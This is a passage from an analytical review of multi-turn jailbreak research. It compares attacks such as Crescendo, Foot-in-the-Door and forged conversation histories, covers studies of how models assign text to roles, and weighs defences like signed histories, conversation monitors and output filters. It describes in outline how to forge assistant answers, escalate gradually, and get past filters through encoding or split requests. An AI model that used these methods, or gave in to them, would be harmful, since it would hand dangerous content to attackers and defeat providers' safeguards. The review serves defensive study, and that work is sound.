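| Attack | 50 calls, own judge | 10 calls, own judge | 50 calls, all three judges | 10 calls, all three judges |
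|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Cutting the budget from 50 calls to ten reduced ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 points across the four target models, X-Teaming's by 16 to 31 and Chain of Attack's by 12 to 35. The cut left ActorBreaker with one plan for a conversation instead of five, and X-Teaming with one instead of ten. Much of these two methods' success had come from trying another plan after one failed.

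With a smaller budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell by at most 7.5 points. Crescendo's changed little, from a 3.2-point drop on one model to a 5.0-point rise on another. A smaller budget shouldn't make an attack better, so the rise gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance.

The extra calls did not help Crescendo, which is some evidence that its success depends on more than retries. The evidence is limited because the first few tries usually add the most, and ten calls still allow several tries. It also comes from a different model and a different version of the attack than the estimate that 20 tries could explain Crescendo's lead over single-turn attacks on circuit breakers.

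Changing the judge had an even larger effect on some attacks. With 50 calls, the stricter rule reduced Foot-in-the-Door's success rate by 59 to 69 points, Chain of Attack's by 42 to 60, and Crescendo's by 5 to 9. On GPT-5, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, which would move it from among the strongest attacks to the weakest.

The stricter rule may somewhat underrate attacks that use lenient judges. An attack stops when its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge can end it when the answer is only mildly harmful. With a stricter judge, the same attack might have continued and obtained a more harmful answer.

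With both controls in place, Crescendo was the strongest attack on three of the four models. The exception was GPT-5, where X-Teaming reached 25.2% and Crescendo 18.3%. Crescendo had ranked only fourth of five on GPT-4o when the attacks had the larger budget and used their own judges.

The researchers then swapped components between the attacks. The method for writing messages made the most difference, while the rules for revising a failed message or deciding when to retry had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message after seeing the previous answer. The researchers suggest that this may explain their strength, but the two methods also differ from the others in other ways. A multi-turn attack can also work well without reacting to the target's answers, as the strong results of Feng and colleagues' attacker show.

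*MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, so its results don't establish that a conversation beats a single message. They do show that changing the budget or the judge can shift success rates by as much as the gains other studies attribute to conversation. For example, the 51-point gap in Reddy and colleagues' results is smaller than the effect of changing Foot-in-the-Door's judge.

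### Which turns matter

If a conversation adds something, removing parts of it should make the attack fail. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Turns Matter* by removing one earlier exchange at a time, both the attacker's message and the target's answer. They kept the last message the same and had the target answer it again.

In successful attacks, removing an exchange made the answer safe 47.1% of the time. He and colleagues call these exchanges critical and the other 52.9% redundant. In failed attacks, removing an exchange made the answer harmful 5.9% of the time, so some exchanges may have stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

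The share of critical turns is probably overestimated, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose the last message of a successful attack has a 70% chance of getting a harmful answer with the full conversation in place. A second answer would be safe 30% of the time even if the researchers removed nothing. Sampling another answer with the full conversation would show how often this happens.

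The share of redundant turns may also be an overestimate. If two exchanges establish the same point, the attack can still work if either one is removed, but not if both are. Both would then count as redundant, although the attack needs one of them.

Even a perfect version of this test would not distinguish between the conversation and packaging explanations, because removing an exchange removes its content as well as a turn. A single message with the same content might work just as well, and it might also fail with the same part removed. The test supports only the claim that some of the earlier text matters.

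He and colleagues used their measurements to train an attacker, giving more credit to the turns that seemed to contribute. Its success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest comparable method's. This suggests that the measurements are informative, although the training also penalized refusals and messages that strayed from the goal.

They also found that whether it helps to continue after a refusal depends on the target. Attacks on a small Qwen model could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, rarely did. Against a model like that, an attacker would probably do better to start a new conversation.

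The same study compares some single-turn and multi-turn attacks using one judge, and the results again depend on the target. Averaged over three models and three sets of requests, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 40.9% of the time, more often than two of the multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack (36.6%) and Crescendo (28.7%).

gpt-oss-20b was the only model on which the multi-turn methods did better than the single-turn ones. None of the three single-turn methods exceeded 5.5% on any set of requests, while Crescendo reached 7% to 11% and ActorAttack 27% to 41%. This is the best evidence in these studies that several messages can succeed where one usually fails. It may also explain why other comparisons vary so much, since a conversation can add little when a well-written single message already works on the target.

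Retries could still account for much of ActorAttack's lead. *MT-JailBench* tested a version of it, called ActorBreaker, and found that a smaller budget weakened it more than any other attack tested. If each message had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 13 independent tries to reach 41%. The benchmark's larger budget allowed up to 50 calls, though He and colleagues may have set a different limit.

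## Does it matter who wrote the model's earlier answer?

The assistant label does not record who wrote a message, so a forged answer with the same words as a real one gives the model the same input, and the model is just as likely to comply. Only a provider that signs or stores the conversation history could tell the two apart.

Forging the model's earlier answer can still help an attacker, who can choose words the model would not have written. The model may also give those words extra weight because they have the assistant label or sound like its own writing. Only this extra weight would support the idea that these attacks exploit misplaced trust in the conversation record.

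### Forged histories on 18 models

Russinovich and Salem published the Context Compliance Attack in March 2025. The attacker forges an earlier answer in which the model discusses a sensitive subject and offers to say more, then accepts the offer. Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models with 11 categories of sensitive task, five times per task. They counted it as successful on a task if any of the five trials produced the forbidden content, and they checked the outputs by hand.

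Sixteen of the 18 models produced forbidden content for at least some tasks, usually on the first trial. Both Llama 2 models resisted every time, while both Llama 3.1 models produced it for all 11 tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted on five of the tasks.

These results show that a forged history is often enough to jailbreak a model, but not how much it raises the success rate, because the study doesn't report how the models responded to direct requests. The tasks vary widely in severity, and some models might have carried out the mildest ones without any jailbreak. Allowing five trials per task also makes success more likely.

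Russinovich and Salem also noticed that after a model gave in on one topic, it could become more likely to reveal related details. They give no figures for this.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, report similar success with more tries. Using forged histories and ten tries per request, they reached success rates of 89% on a small Llama 3.1 model and 82% on GPT-4o. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance per try would be enough to reach 89%.

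Their results also suggest that resistance to one kind of jailbreak does not carry over to another. Two older one-message jailbreaks were 67% and 99% less successful on the small Llama 3.1 model than on a small Llama 2 model. But Russinovich and Salem found the newer models far more vulnerable to forged histories than the older ones. Meta may have trained Llama 3.1 against known one-message jailbreaks without covering forged answers, though neither study tested that.

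### What the forged answer has to contain

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a forged conversation make a jailbreak succeed. Their attack has three messages: a milder rewording of the harmful request, a forged answer that already contains some harmful content, and a follow-up that asks for more. The target model receives all three at once and answers only the last.

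The attack is based on the premise that safety training focuses on harmful questions and often overlooks harmful text earlier in the conversation. The tests used requests from HarmBench on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An answer counted as a success only if another model gave it the highest of five harm scores. With up to three forged dialogues per request, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time on average.

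The more informative tests used one dialogue per request and changed one or more of its parts:

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All three messages | 78.7% |
| No opening request | 75.6% |
| Original harmful request in place of the milder one | 57.2% |
| Milder request alone, with no forged answer or follow-up | 48.5% |
| Forged answer reduced to an agreement to help | 40.5% |

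Adding the forged answer and the follow-up raised the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points. Removing the opening request made little difference, so those two messages were enough to convey what the attacker wanted.

The results only partly support the premise about questions and context. On average, a forged answer after the original harmful request worked better than the milder request alone (57.2% against 48.5%). On GPT-4.1, the milder request alone worked better (51.0% against 20.0%). An openly harmful question in the history apparently still made that model refuse, despite the answer that followed. These comparisons do not test the premise directly, because they do not present the same harmful content once as a question and once as context.

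The last row matters most for the question of trust, because a forged agreement by itself did worse than no earlier answer. If a model complies because it seems to have agreed already, the forged agreement should have been enough. This result is also a reason to doubt that the fabricated acceptance in the 2023 ChatGPT study, which contained only agreement, had much effect.

This comparison may understate the effect of a bare agreement, though. In the full attack, the follow-up asks the model to go beyond the answer it has supposedly given. After a bare agreement, there is no such answer, so the follow-up may have made less sense. In the 2023 study, the question after the acceptance could be understood on its own.

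The attacker supplies harmful content and then counts harmful content in the reply as a success, but a model that only rephrased the forged answer would have given the attacker little new. Miao and colleagues checked GPT-4o's replies for copying with BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.32 for single words and 0.11 when they included phrases of up to four words. These scores make wholesale copying unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that different wording does not prove the content was new.

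A second version of the attack gives better evidence that the models added content of their own. Its forged answer contained only an outline, and the follow-up asked for the missing detail. It succeeded 73.3% of the time with one dialogue per request, not far below the rate for the version with a complete answer.

### Answers that the model really gave

In the Contextual Interaction Attack by Cheng and colleagues, the target model writes the earlier answers itself, responding to two preliminary questions before it receives the harmful request. Human judges rated the attack successful on 86% of 50 requests for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 52% for Llama 2 7B and 12% for Claude 2.

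Llama 2 7B is one of the two models that resisted every forged history in the Context Compliance study, so a real conversation jailbroke a model that forged ones had not. The two studies used different requests, and Cheng and colleagues prepared preliminary questions for each request, so the difference could come from better preparation.

Invented answers can achieve very little on their own. Cheng and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier method that puts five invented examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. The earlier method succeeded on no more than 14% of requests on any model. Miao and colleagues tested an attack that uses a long list of such examples, and its success rate averaged 6.7%. Invented answers to other questions seem to help much less than an answer on the subject of the request.

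In their small test on Llama 2 13B, with each of the 15 requests tried twice, Cheng and colleagues also varied how they delivered the conversation:

| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, no preliminary questions | 20.0% |
| Both preliminary questions and the request in one message, no earlier answers | 40.0% |
| Both preliminary questions in one message, then the request after a real answer | 73.3% |
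| Two preliminary questions with real answers in turn, then the request | 87.6% |
| The same questions and real answers, pasted into one message with the request | About 87.6% |
| The same questions with another model's answers, pasted into one message with the request | 93.3% |

The second and fifth rows both use a single message and differ mainly in whether it includes the answers. Including them raised success from 40% to nearly 88%. Putting the answers in their own turns with the assistant label did not raise it further.

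In the last row, answers from Mixtral, an open model with weaker safeguards, worked slightly better than Llama 2's own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models give the most weight to their own writing. Cheng and colleagues explain that Llama 2 sometimes refused a preliminary question, which spoiled the attack before the final request. Those refusals could have hidden a preference for its own text. The difference is also only about two of the 30 runs, so the two sources may have been equally effective.

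### Moving the answer into the user's message

Pasting an earlier answer into the user's message keeps its words but removes its assistant label. Miao and colleagues also tried this with their forged dialogues. The success rate fell from 78.7% to 74.8% when they joined the three parts with line breaks, and to 74.6% when they also typed the role names into the text. The effect varied between models. With line breaks only, the success rate fell from 69.0% to 56.0% on Llama 3 8B but rose from 82.0% to 86.0% on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

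A later study, *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger loss. It used a program that writes a simulated conversation, scores the target's answer for harm from 0 to 5, and bases new attempts on the higher-scoring ones. The program had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests on four open models. The researchers then compared the resulting conversations with the same text in one user message and with the final message alone.

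| Study | Earlier answers with the assistant label | The same text in the user's message | No earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real answers, one model | 87.6% | About 87.6% | 40.0% |
| Miao and colleagues, forged answers, eight models | 78.7% | 74.6% to 74.8% | 48.5% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, forged answers, four models | 90.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% |

The last row counts only answers with the highest harm score. If a score of 4 also counts, the three rates are 97.5%, 73.5% and 37.5%, so pasting lowers the rate by 24 points instead of 61. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the attack works because of how the conversation is organised, not because of its content.

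That conclusion is too strong, because the program selected conversations that worked as separate messages. Suppose that 10% of candidate conversations work as separate messages, 10% work as a single message, and half of those that work in one form also work in the other. The form then makes no difference on average. But a search through 100 candidates sent as separate messages would almost always find one that works, and that conversation would have only a 50% chance of working when pasted into a single message. A search that used single messages from the start would produce the opposite result.

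Selection may not account for the whole gap, but a fair comparison would run a separate search for each form. Miao and colleagues wrote their dialogues without feedback from the target, which avoids this problem. Their difference of about four points is therefore the better estimate of how much the label and the separate turns add.

The baseline in the newer study is also uncertain. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model, the study reports a 0% success rate for direct requests in one place and 48% in another, with success defined as a score of 4 or higher in both cases. The 48% may come from the final messages of the simulated conversations, which could be worded differently from the original requests.

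In a transfer test from May 2026, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed 40 attacks that had earned the highest score on gpt-oss-120b. On GPT-5, 70% of them succeeded, compared with 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. The test did not try the attacks without their forged answers, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from how the two models treat forged history.

### How a model assigns text to a role

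Pasting removes an answer's label but not its style, so the model may still treat the pasted answer as its own. If so, the record explanation predicts only a small loss from pasting. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call probes, on models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text.

A probe distinguishes five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. It works from the model's hidden state for each token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives

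P(role | hₜ)

for each of the five roles. Because the training text was identical under every label, a high probability means that the hidden state resembles the effect of that label.

In the gardening chat, the probe's average for the model's reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 85% with the user label, and 83% with no labels.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations on four open models, moving the user's messages under the label for tool output. The probes still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. For system prompts, position mattered more than the label. The later text appeared, the lower the probability the probes gave it of being a system prompt, and adding system labels did not change that.

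The researchers then checked whether confusion about roles predicts successful attacks. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. These results provide a baseline, which the Context Compliance study lacks. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models and above 80% on the other three.

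On average, the probes gave the forged reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning. Rewording the forged reasoning to remove the style reduced its probability to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time where this probability was lowest and 90% where it was highest.

Part of that trend repeats an earlier result. Half of the 626 attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones, and the originals were already known to succeed far more often. A rise in success within each half would be more convincing. In a separate test that comes closer to this, the researchers used the same command in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file and changed only the text around it. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the probe rated the command more likely to be user text.

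This is strong evidence that models can mistake the source of a text and that the mistake affects what they do, but only indirect evidence about a forged earlier answer. The attacks imitated reasoning and user commands, which a model normally acts on. An earlier answer doesn't have the same function, and a model might take it as its own without treating it as binding. The probes also covered only four models, all with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

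*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) suggests that models may differ in how they mark their own messages. Some of the chat models it covers have an internal signal for text they wrote, and adding this signal to a user message led the model to claim the message as its own. Twelve other models had no such signal. This difference could explain why Miao and colleagues found that moving an answer out of the assistant's turn mattered a lot for one model and hardly at all for another.

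Evidence that apparent authorship changes a model's behaviour comes from a setting without any harmful requests. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against an answer and recorded how often they changed it. In one condition the argument was anonymous, and in the other the prompt told the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session. The measure is a simple difference:

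effect of attribution = flip rate when attributed to the model − flip rate when anonymous

The effect was positive for all seven models and averaged 7.1 percentage points. Because the argument was the same in both conditions, better wording cannot explain the result. But changing an answer to a question is different from dropping a refusal, and a sentence in the prompt, not a role label, identified the argument's supposed author. The study shows that a model can give more weight to words presented as its own, and suggests that the extra weight is modest.

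### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the words of an earlier answer from its apparent author in a jailbreak. To do that, researchers could take one answer and give it to a model in four ways:

- **Real answer:** the model wrote it earlier in the conversation, and it has the assistant label.
- **Forged answer:** the researchers insert the same words with the assistant label.
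- **Quotation:** the user's message contains the same words and attributes them to someone else.
- **Absent:** the earlier answer is missing.

All four conditions would need the same final request, number of tries and judge. The request would also have to make sense without the earlier answer. Otherwise, the attack could fail in the last condition just because the request refers to an answer that isn't there.

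Let s be the success rate in each condition. The total effect of a forged answer then splits into two parts:

s(forged) − s(absent) = [s(forged) − s(quotation)] + [s(quotation) − s(absent)]

The first bracket is the effect of presenting the words as the model's own, and the second is the effect of the words themselves. As a rough estimate from Miao and colleagues' figures, the first accounts for 3.9 points of the 30.2-point total effect and the second for 26.3. Their data do not fully fit the design, because the pasted answer was not attributed to anyone and the version without it also lacked the follow-up. If the model still treats pasted text as its own, an explicit quotation could reduce success more than pasting did.

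A difference of four points is also hard to detect. With success rates near 77%, researchers would need roughly 1,700 independent tests per condition for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 20 points, they would need about 70. Using the same requests in every condition would probably reduce the number of tests needed.

The comparison between the real and the forged answer serves mainly as a check. The visible input is identical, so any difference beyond chance would have to come from something else, such as earlier reasoning that the provider has kept. The researchers would have to exclude cases in which the real answer was a refusal, because forging the same refusal would not test whether agreement helps. How often a model refuses at that point is a separate question, and forgery gives an attacker an obvious advantage when the model would have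 refused.

This design still cannot show whether a model prefers text that it really wrote to text that another model wrote. For that, the texts have to differ. Researchers could take answer a from model A and answer b from model B, and put each into the history of both models. If s(A, b) is the success rate on model A with answer b in its history, the advantage of a model's own text is

½ · {[s(A, a) − s(A, b)] + [s(B, b) − s(B, a)]}

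Suppose that attacks on A succeed 70% of the time with its own answer and 60% with B's, while attacks on B succeed 50% of the time with either. The average advantage of using a model's own answer is then ½ · (10 + 0) = 5 points. Any extra usefulness that A's answer has with both models raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. The result with Mixtral's answers in the study by Cheng and colleagues gives only the first difference, about −6 points, so it cannot separate the effect of Llama 2 seeing its own writing from the quality of the two sets of answers.

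Researchers could also check whether the model notices the forgery. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models whether someone had inserted text into their earlier answers, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Asking the same question at the end of each test conversation would show whether forged answers work less well on models that can detect them. Researchers would have to ask it after the harmful request, since asking earlier could make the model suspicious and change the result.

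## What each explanation implies for defence

Each explanation of staged jailbreaks suggests a different remedy. If models put too much trust in the conversation record, providers should stop callers from forging it. If conversation itself weakens refusals, a safety system has to read whole conversations. If the steps are only a way of presenting the request, how it arrives matters less, and a provider can judge the model's answer and limit how often an attacker tries. A provider can use all three remedies together, but they stop different attacks and burden other users in different ways.

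### Signing the history

Russinovich and Salem suggested two ways to protect the conversation history. The provider can store it on its own servers, or sign it cryptographically and let callers keep it. They considered signatures more scalable, because storing every user's chats is expensive.

A simple version uses a secret key K that never leaves the provider's servers. When the model answers, the server puts the key and the conversation through a function F, which produces a short code called a tag:

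τₜ = F(K, Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ)

Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before turn t, qₜ is the user's message and rₜ is the model's answer. The server returns the tag with the answer, and the caller sends both back with the next message. The server then reruns F on the history it receives. If the caller has changed even one character, the result almost certainly won't match the tag, and the server rejects the request. The caller can't compute a new tag without the key.

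Suppose the model recommended basil in the soup chat. If a caller changes "basil" to "cinnamon", the check fails because the caller has only the tag for basil. The check also fails if the caller invents the whole answer, because the caller then has no tag.

The tag has to cover the earlier conversation as well as the answer. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to offer more detail in a harmless chat, then copy that offer and its tag into a conversation about something dangerous.

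Signatures would block the Context Compliance Attack in its original form, where the forged answer has the assistant label. But an attacker could paste the same text into the user's message, which needs no signature. In tests by Miao and colleagues, this lowered the attack's success rate by only about four percentage points. Signatures also don't stop Crescendo, because the model wrote all the earlier answers itself.

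If a model mistakes pasted text for its own because of the text's style, the fix has to come from training. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to give system and developer instructions priority over anything in the user's message. That should help against a jailbreak preamble meant to redefine the model's role. It may help less against a fabricated answer, which contains no instruction and only makes compliance look like the natural continuation.

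No signature scheme can stop someone who runs an open model from forging the chat history, since that person controls the software that assembles the input and can leave out the check. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model, so that it rejects any history with an invalid signature, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore signatures. The model's real answers also need valid signatures for the chat to continue, so whoever runs it needs access to a signing key and could use that key to sign forged ones.

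### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic now signs part of the record. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which callers send back with later messages. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, each block has a signature that the API uses to check that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before the block are unchanged. Each block also records the previous one, so a developer can remove blocks from the start of a conversation but not from the middle. If the check fails, the API returns an error by default, but developers can have it drop the affected block and all later ones instead.

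According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company introduced the check on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1, for accounts created since 31 August. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, enforce it for every account.

The stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The developer documentation gives the broader purpose of stopping people from replaying reasoning under different and possibly adversarial instructions. That is closer to the problem of forged histories, but it still concerns reasoning and not ordinary answers.

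A history without thinking blocks contains no signature to check. Anthropic's *Create a Message* still tells callers to supply the earlier turns of a conversation, including the assistant's. The check therefore doesn't rule out a fully fabricated history, although the model may refuse to go along with it. Most of the forged conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed on Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 failed. This was months before the check existed, so something else must have stopped them, such as training or a filter.

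Anthropic has also stopped accepting prefills, starting with its Claude 4.6 models. An attacker can no longer write the first words of the model's answer, but can still write an earlier answer in the conversation.

The API makes one exception, which shows how a provider could verify text that a caller sends back. When a model begins an answer and then refuses, the API can give the caller a token for retrying the request on another model. With that token, the caller may prefill the partial answer, even if the second model normally rejects prefills. By default, the API returns an error if the retry doesn't match the original request and partial answer.

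Anthropic has offered server-held history in beta since November 2026, under the name "message threads". A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. This limits how much the company has to store, but someone who returns to a chat the next day needs a program that has kept its own copy. Threads are meant to make requests smaller and faster, and they are optional for developers.

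Keeping the conversation history on the server gives little protection if callers can choose to send their own history instead, as they still can with OpenAI and Google. The server could also end up storing forged assistant messages if it accepts earlier assistant turns in the opening request.

### Costs to legitimate users

Developers have good reasons to write or edit conversation history. Many include worked examples written as assistant messages. A provider that required a signature on every assistant message would have to reject these examples or exempt them. Anthropic's check avoids this problem because it only detects changes, so examples at the start of a conversation pass as long as they stay the same.

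Programs often summarise or delete the oldest messages in a conversation because a model can process only a limited amount of text. Anthropic says this shortening is probably the most common reason that developers will have to adapt to its check. For a program that does its own summarising, Anthropic recommends starting again with a single user message that contains a summary and the next instruction. It says this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads.

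Letting callers write the summary would weaken a scheme meant to stop forgery, because a caller could claim in it that the model has already agreed to something. The API can also write summaries itself, and the provider could close this gap by accepting only those. But developers would then depend on the provider to decide which details to keep, although Anthropic lets them supply their own instructions for the summary.

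Some edits are much smaller. Programs that let a model use tools often add a reminder after each result and delete it before the next request. Deleting it now makes the check fail, so Anthropic has introduced a kind of message that stays in the history but is hidden from the model after one turn. In the meantime, developers can keep working by dropping the affected thinking blocks, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for. Developers who leave the history unchanged get cheaper and faster responses because the API can reuse work from earlier requests.

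Chats that move between providers are the hardest case, because a second provider can't check a tag made with the first provider's secret key. Public-key signatures would solve this, because anyone can check them but only the first provider can create them. But a valid signature would prove only where an answer came from, not that it was safe. The attack by Cheng and colleagues also worked with genuine answers from a less guarded model.

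Moving a chat between models can already cause problems, even within one company's range. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to an earlier Claude model, the API drops the thinking blocks that Fable 5.2 produced. OpenRouter, which routes requests to different providers, warns that some providers already return errors when a developer has edited the history before a Fable 5.1 thinking block. OpenRouter passes these errors on for developers to handle.

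### Judging the whole conversation

If conversation weakens refusals, checking each message separately is not enough. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues suggest that a monitor could update its risk estimate after every message and intervene once the estimate crosses a threshold. They recommend testing how early and how reliably it intervenes, as well as whether it eventually detects the attack.

Their own experiments suggest there may be little time to intervene. They ran attacks in which the user's questions became more harmful over four rounds, at different speeds. In one version against a Llama 3 model, the average harm score of the answers was 1.06 in the first round and 1.20 in the second, then jumped to 4.36 in the third. Scores in the experiment ranged from 1 to almost 5. A monitor that read only the answers would have had almost no warning before the third round, so an earlier warning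 would have required a monitor that also read the questions and detected where they were leading.

*Guarding the Guardrails* measured how well a general-purpose model can recognise such attacks. Its taxonomy drew on a challenge in which 48 students attacked Minerva, a small Italian-English model, and produced 1,364 conversations. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts, or 78.0% when the prompt included the taxonomy.

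With the taxonomy, GPT-5 recognised 13 more conversations and missed only two that it had recognised before, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A list of attack techniques might also make a model more suspicious of ordinary requests, in which case some of the improvement would come with more false alarms.

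GPT-5 also received none of the assistant's messages in this test. A monitor set up that way could recognise the preamble in a staged prompt but would miss the fabricated answer. Crescendo would also be harder to follow, because the user's messages refer to what the model has just written.

In session splitting, the attacker spreads a request over several conversations. To detect this, a provider has to work out which conversations belong to the same person, which reduces users' privacy. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a platform identify which of its customers is behind each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer instead of the whole platform. Similar information could help connect conversations, but not if the attacker uses a different account for each.

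The conversation explanation also implies that developers should train models on conversations, which worked in *SaFeR-Steer*. The training data would need to include both forged histories and gradual escalation, because the results for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 suggest that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

### Judging the answer

If the packaging explanation is right, the best place to check for harmful content is the model's output. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever came before them. A filter that detects them can work against a one-step jailbreak, a staged prompt and Crescendo without identifying the method.

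An attacker can still get past such a filter by asking for the answer in encoded form, or by obtaining it in parts that look harmless separately. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that filters handle common encodings and take the conversation history into account, which means an output filter may need much of the same context as a conversation monitor. They also advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity, because text filters are often easy to get around.

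The study's own scoring system gives some idea of how well software can recognise a harmful answer. It used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether an answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

A filter in a product would have a harder task, because it wouldn't be given the attacker's goal or a list of details to look for. Lowering its threshold could catch more attacks but would also raise more false alarms.

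False alarms matter because most people aren't attackers. Let π be the share of answers that are harmful, with TPR and FPR again the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the filter flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the study's error rates would mean that only about 3% of alarms were correct, or roughly 30 false alarms for every real one. The false-alarm rate on ordinary chats would probably be lower, since the study measured it on replies to harmful requests. Even so, the calculation counts against the argument in *Guarding the Guardrails* that wrongly blocking harmless prompts is the less severe problem, because there could be far more of these errors, even if each one may be less severe.

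When Claude refuses a request before producing any output, Anthropic charges for it in only three categories, one of which covers biology. It chose these because it measures few false positives in them. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates, but the billing rule is a small clue that mistaken refusals are more common in at least some other categories.

The leaderboard also provides the best recent evidence that developers can make models much harder to jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in one of five areas, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

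| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The testers attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including classifiers that Anthropic has used since May 2025. But they tested the finished products and didn't turn off one layer at a time, so we can't tell from the results how much the output filters contributed.

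Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks also does not prove that none exist. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.4% of the possible attacks could be universal, which would be hundreds of thousands of the more than 100 million possible combinations. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, as Crescendo does, so they provide little evidence about it.

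### Limiting retries

A provider can also limit retries after a refusal. If each try has a 4% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who gets three tries with one account succeeds about 12% of the time. But an attacker with five accounts gets 15 tries and succeeds about 46% of the time. Anthropic says distillation campaigns can use thousands of fake accounts, so a per-account limit may mainly stop casual attackers.

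Limits also affect people who rephrase a harmless question after a mistaken refusal. Retrying is common enough that Anthropic lets developers automatically send declined requests to another model.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested how much retries help. They compared a direct request with two kinds of conversation of similar length. In one, the attacker repeated the request with small changes after each refusal. In the other, the attacker used Foot-in-the-Door, which begins with safe questions and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

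| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. If this holds more generally, limiting retries would prevent few jailbreaks, and providers would do better to look for escalation. The results are also evidence against the packaging explanation, which attributes much of conversations' advantage to extra tries.

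However, a lenient judge could account for part of the difference, since Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its success under the stricter rule in *MT-JailBench*. If so, the benefit of escalation could be much smaller than measured. The study also didn't test the escalating questions in a single message, so their wording may have mattered more than their division into turns.

The repeated requests were also at a disadvantage because each one followed a refusal in the same conversation. Retrying in fresh conversations would probably have worked better for the attacker. An effective limit would therefore have to count attempts across conversations, where providers have more trouble recognising a reworded request as a retry.
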